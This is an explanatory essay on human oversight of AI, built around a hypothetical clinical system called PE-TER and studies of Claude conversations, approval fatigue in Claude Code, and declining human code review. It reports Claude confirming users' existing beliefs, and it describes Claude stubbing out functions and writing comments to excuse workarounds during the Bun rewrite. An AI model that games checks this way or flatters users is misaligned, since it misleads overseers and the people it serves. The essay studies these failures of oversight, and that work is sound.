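Candour about the difference in power would mostly be a matter of what the system tells people at the moment they disagree. For PE-TER, this could mean:

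- It begins its reply by stating whether the recommendation has changed, and apologises only for a mistake it can name.
- If it has changed its recommendation, it identifies the fact or argument responsible. If only Dr. Parker's insistence changed it, the program should have kept the original recommendation on the screen beside hers.
- It states what will happen if she does nothing, such as the order going to the pharmacy in ten minutes.
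- It doesn't present an artificial pause as thinking time.
- When it refers to past cases, it shows how it selected them and links to the rest.

Describing the capability gap itself is harder. A system that is right in 89% of its disagreements with a doctor could truthfully remind her of this every time she objected. She might then stop objecting, even in the 11% of cases where she is right. Hiding the figure would be no better, since she needs it to decide how much weight to give the system. Telling her where the system does badly would help more. In the earlier illustration, the doctor was right in 61% of disagreements about unusual patients, so an honest warning that a patient is unusual would give her a reason to speak up.

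Developers could test a system's candour by asking users, after a disagreement, whether it changed its recommendation. If many of them answered wrongly, the system's politeness would be misleading them. A hospital could run the same test with its own staff, checking their answers against the order PE-TER actually sent.

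## Records of how people use AI in decisions

Records of ordinary use show what people do with AI systems when no researcher has set the task. A hospital would be using such a record if it compared its doctors' answers with the orders PE-TER sent. These records can cover far more people than an experiment, but nobody randomly assigned those people to different systems, so the records rarely show what caused what. The companies that hold the records decide who may study them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several large studies of its own products.

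### Handing over personal decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

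Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when those aren't her priorities. It might also draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly coded the *potential* for disempowerment:

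| Potential for | What the researchers looked for | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI could mislead the user about reality | It confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves decisions that involve her values to the AI | She hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

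One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

The most common severe form was potential for distorted beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The other two also occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Because these cases are so rare, even a low rate of misclassification matters. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

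The overall rate is low partly because much of the use is technical. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 5% for conversations about health and wellness and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. The health rate is more useful than the overall rate for a patient who asks a chatbot about blood thinners.

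In one group of conversations about dating, users repeatedly asked what to say next. Claude wrote the exact messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Where users' beliefs were at risk, Claude usually endorsed what they already thought, most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Users often sought this confirmation and built on it, so the risk grew as the conversation continued.

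### Potential for harm and harm observed

Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor to explain the difference between potential and actual harm. The doctor could disempower a patient because she controls his access to medicines and shapes how he understands his illness. She actually disempowers him if she fails to act in what he considers his best interests. Similarly, a conversation can count as risky because the user did whatever Claude suggested, even if the suggestion was excellent and the user was later glad of it.

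The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted a message she had sent. Some users wrote "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted. The researchers found signs of harm from distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, from distorted actions in 0.018%, and from distorted value judgments in none.

These figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. Some of the cases could also be false positives, since someone may regret a message because it didn't get the reply she wanted rather than because it misrepresented her. The study also didn't compare these users with people who asked a friend for advice, or asked nobody, some of whom would have regretted the result too.

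In conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, potential for disempowerment seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The timing matches the release of two new Claude models, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. As in the experiments on sycophancy, people may like replies that serve them badly. But some may have wanted someone else to decide and liked the decision. These cases can't be told apart from a rating given straight after a conversation, so a developer who trains a model on such ratings could unintentionally make it more disempowering.

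### Letting an agent work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people let Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, act without approval for each step. At the time, the default settings required users to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

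Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do it by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be a better use of their attention than approving every harmless command. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this view, since in about a third of interruptions they were correcting Claude or giving it missing technical information.

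The same figures also fit weaker oversight. A user who approves each action can object by refusing one, but with automatic approval she has to interrupt. Suppose that in every 100 turns she used to refuse eight actions and interrupt five times, and now she refuses none and interrupts nine times. Her interruptions have almost doubled, but her total objections have fallen from 13 to nine. A better measure would divide the total number of refusals and interruptions by the number of actions that could do serious harm.

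The experienced users may also have been more willing to rely on agents from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses let people object to a design before Claude builds on it, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

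Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Across Anthropic's wider business customers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are hardest to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers made later.

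### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests may stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

The gap suggests that people save their objections for plans, where one objection can change a lot of work. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If only one request in 200 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused all the dangerous requests and nothing else would approve 99.5%.

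To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

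This is direct evidence that people approve many requests without considering them, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either, because testers who clicked through everything might have reached their fiftieth request sooner than careful ones.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to justify replacing users' approvals with an automated check by default on several subscription plans. Because the default changed, a later rise in automatic approval would be weak evidence that people trust the agent more. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he worries more about attackers hiding instructions for the agent in the material it reads.

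### Twice the code, less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that does not develop the coding tools examined. The company provided data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging them into the product.

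The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

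The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
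| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

People reviewed more pull requests even though the share they reviewed fell. If the earlier shares also held in early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests then and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, for every 100 there had been in early 2025, there were about 310, and people reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unreviewed. The number reviewed more than doubled, while the number left unreviewed grew about ninefold. This is the expected result when review time is limited and reviewers' hours grow more slowly than the work.

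Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes, so a person no longer had even formal authority over each of them.

The developers eventually merged 85% of their pull requests, down from 91%. *Reversions*, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If quality held up, much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. But reversion counts don't capture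 faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

After the target was announced, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had begun reviewing them. So the fall in human review was a change in how the whole company worked, not a result of reviewers approving AI-labelled changes without scrutiny.

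### Careful in some places, absent in others

Evidence from public code is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. But the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether they used AI. Human comments per thousand lines also declined, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

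*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying because people who know a project less well are probably less able to spot an AI system's mistakes.

In other projects, people seem to choose what to check. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost nothing without review. In projects that do skip some reviews, people left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of their bug fixes. They seem to have judged changes to tests less risky, which may be wrong, since a faulty test can hide faults in the code it is supposed to check. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found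 that projects merged agents' changes faster than people's, but that changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average.

Oversight can therefore become better targeted and erode at the same time. A company could review its riskiest changes carefully while losing track of the rest. The harm from the unreviewed changes is what matters, and review rates don't measure it.

### One engineer, eleven days

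Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used a Claude model it had not yet released, so this too is a developer's account of its own product.

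As many as 64 instances of Claude worked at the same time, writing up to about 1,300 lines a minute. The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. Reading one line a second without sleeping, Sumner would have needed more than 11 days to get through them. He supervised the way the agents worked instead:

- He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from one language into the other. Claude turned this into a written guide, which he read over.
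- He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before applying it to the rest.
- For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the instructions that had caused it, so that he didn't have to correct the code by hand.
- He had at least two other instances of Claude look for faults in each piece of work. They saw the changes but not the reasoning of the instance that had made them.
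- He relied on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and did not depend on the language of the program.

At one point Sumner wanted all the code to *compile*, meaning to pass the checks that turn it into a working program. Claude made some of it compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed that it was writing long comments to excuse its workarounds, and told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He said the problem stopped within hours. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that agents can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so people need to review how an agent works as well as its results.

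Sumner's disagreement was meaningful in the sense used here because he objected in time and changed the outcome. He could do this without judging each step because he knew the program extremely well and because a translation has a clear standard of success, which is that the new version should behave like the old one. Dr. Parker has no equivalent reference against which to check PE-TER's recommendation for her patient.

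Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code. This suggests that the Rust translation of Bun is in real use, but it doesn't show how many faults remain. One successful project, described by the person who ran it, also can't show how often this kind of supervision works.

### What an approval log leaves out

The time a person takes to approve an AI's recommendation is hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital's log shows that PE-TER recommended a full dose and that Dr. Parker approved it eight seconds later. She may have been careless, or she may already have spent 20 minutes with the patient and chosen the same dose. If she had taken four minutes, she might have been reviewing the recommendation carefully or talking on the phone. Silent approvals in software are equally hard to interpret.

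A log also can't show what people would have decided alone. Suppose PE-TER recommends a full dose for 100 patients and the doctors approve 95. If they would have given that dose to 94 of these patients anyway, PE-TER made almost no difference. If they would have given it to only 60, PE-TER changed the treatment of at least 35 patients. The log would look the same in both cases.

The hospital could learn more by asking doctors, in a random sample of cases, to record their own choice before seeing PE-TER's recommendation. It would then know how often they changed their minds after seeing it. It would still need to follow the patients, or have independent experts review the cases, to find out whether the changes were improvements.

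### Whether overseeing wears people down

Even people who oversee an AI system well at first may get worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while checking more material than she can follow.
2. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
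3. Since the agent does most of the work, she gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the project.
4. When a rare and serious fault occurs, she is less able to deal with it than someone who had been doing the work.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As an automatic system improves, its operator gets less practice but is left with harder cases.

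Mitchell and colleagues add that a feedback loop could arise without anyone intending it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a model, hurried approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later approvals even more hurried.

The cited evidence includes decades of research on automation, which supports the general worry that human overseers may lose ability. The evidence about AI is newer and less direct. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent. In other cited work, developers say they feel distant from the code they have to review, and experienced programmers rely too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar language. None of the cited studies tracked the same overseers for years to see whether their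 ability declines.

Fatigue and lost skill are also different problems. The testers who missed more dangerous commands late in a session might have recovered after a break, but a doctor who has not chosen a treatment unaided for five years would need practice. Sharma and colleagues add that losing a skill is not always disempowering. People who can no longer navigate by the stars can use GPS. That comparison fits the doctor less well, because without the skill she may be unable to tell when PE-TER has chosen a bad treatment.

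One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. This makes adapting harder, but not impossible. Sumner's methods, and perhaps those of Claude Code's experienced users, look like adaptation. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read them.

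### Keeping overseers able to object

Besides the kinds of friction described earlier, Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to how organisations run oversight:

- **Ask for fewer approvals.** The agent works freely within set limits and presents related actions together. Software first checks anything that doesn't need human judgment.
- **Keep people in practice.** Overseers regularly do the work without AI.
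- **Limit fatigue.** Organisations require breaks, rotate people between tasks and split long periods of oversight into shifts.
- **Change the incentives.** The person who approves the work should not benefit from approving it, and her employer should not judge her by how much she gets through.
- **Watch for declining attention.** Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who asks for no more evidence when the stakes rise.
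- **Plant known errors.** If an overseer misses one, she takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to game the measure. A doctor who knows that the hospital times her reviews can leave the screen open longer without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game because she has to find them. They also work even when her judgment has declined, whereas training her to notice her own fatigue depends on that judgment.

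The position paper does not test these measures together. Some would also need adapting for medicine. If a hospital planted a wrong dose among PE-TER's real recommendations, it would need a reliable way to stop the order before a nurse could give the dose.
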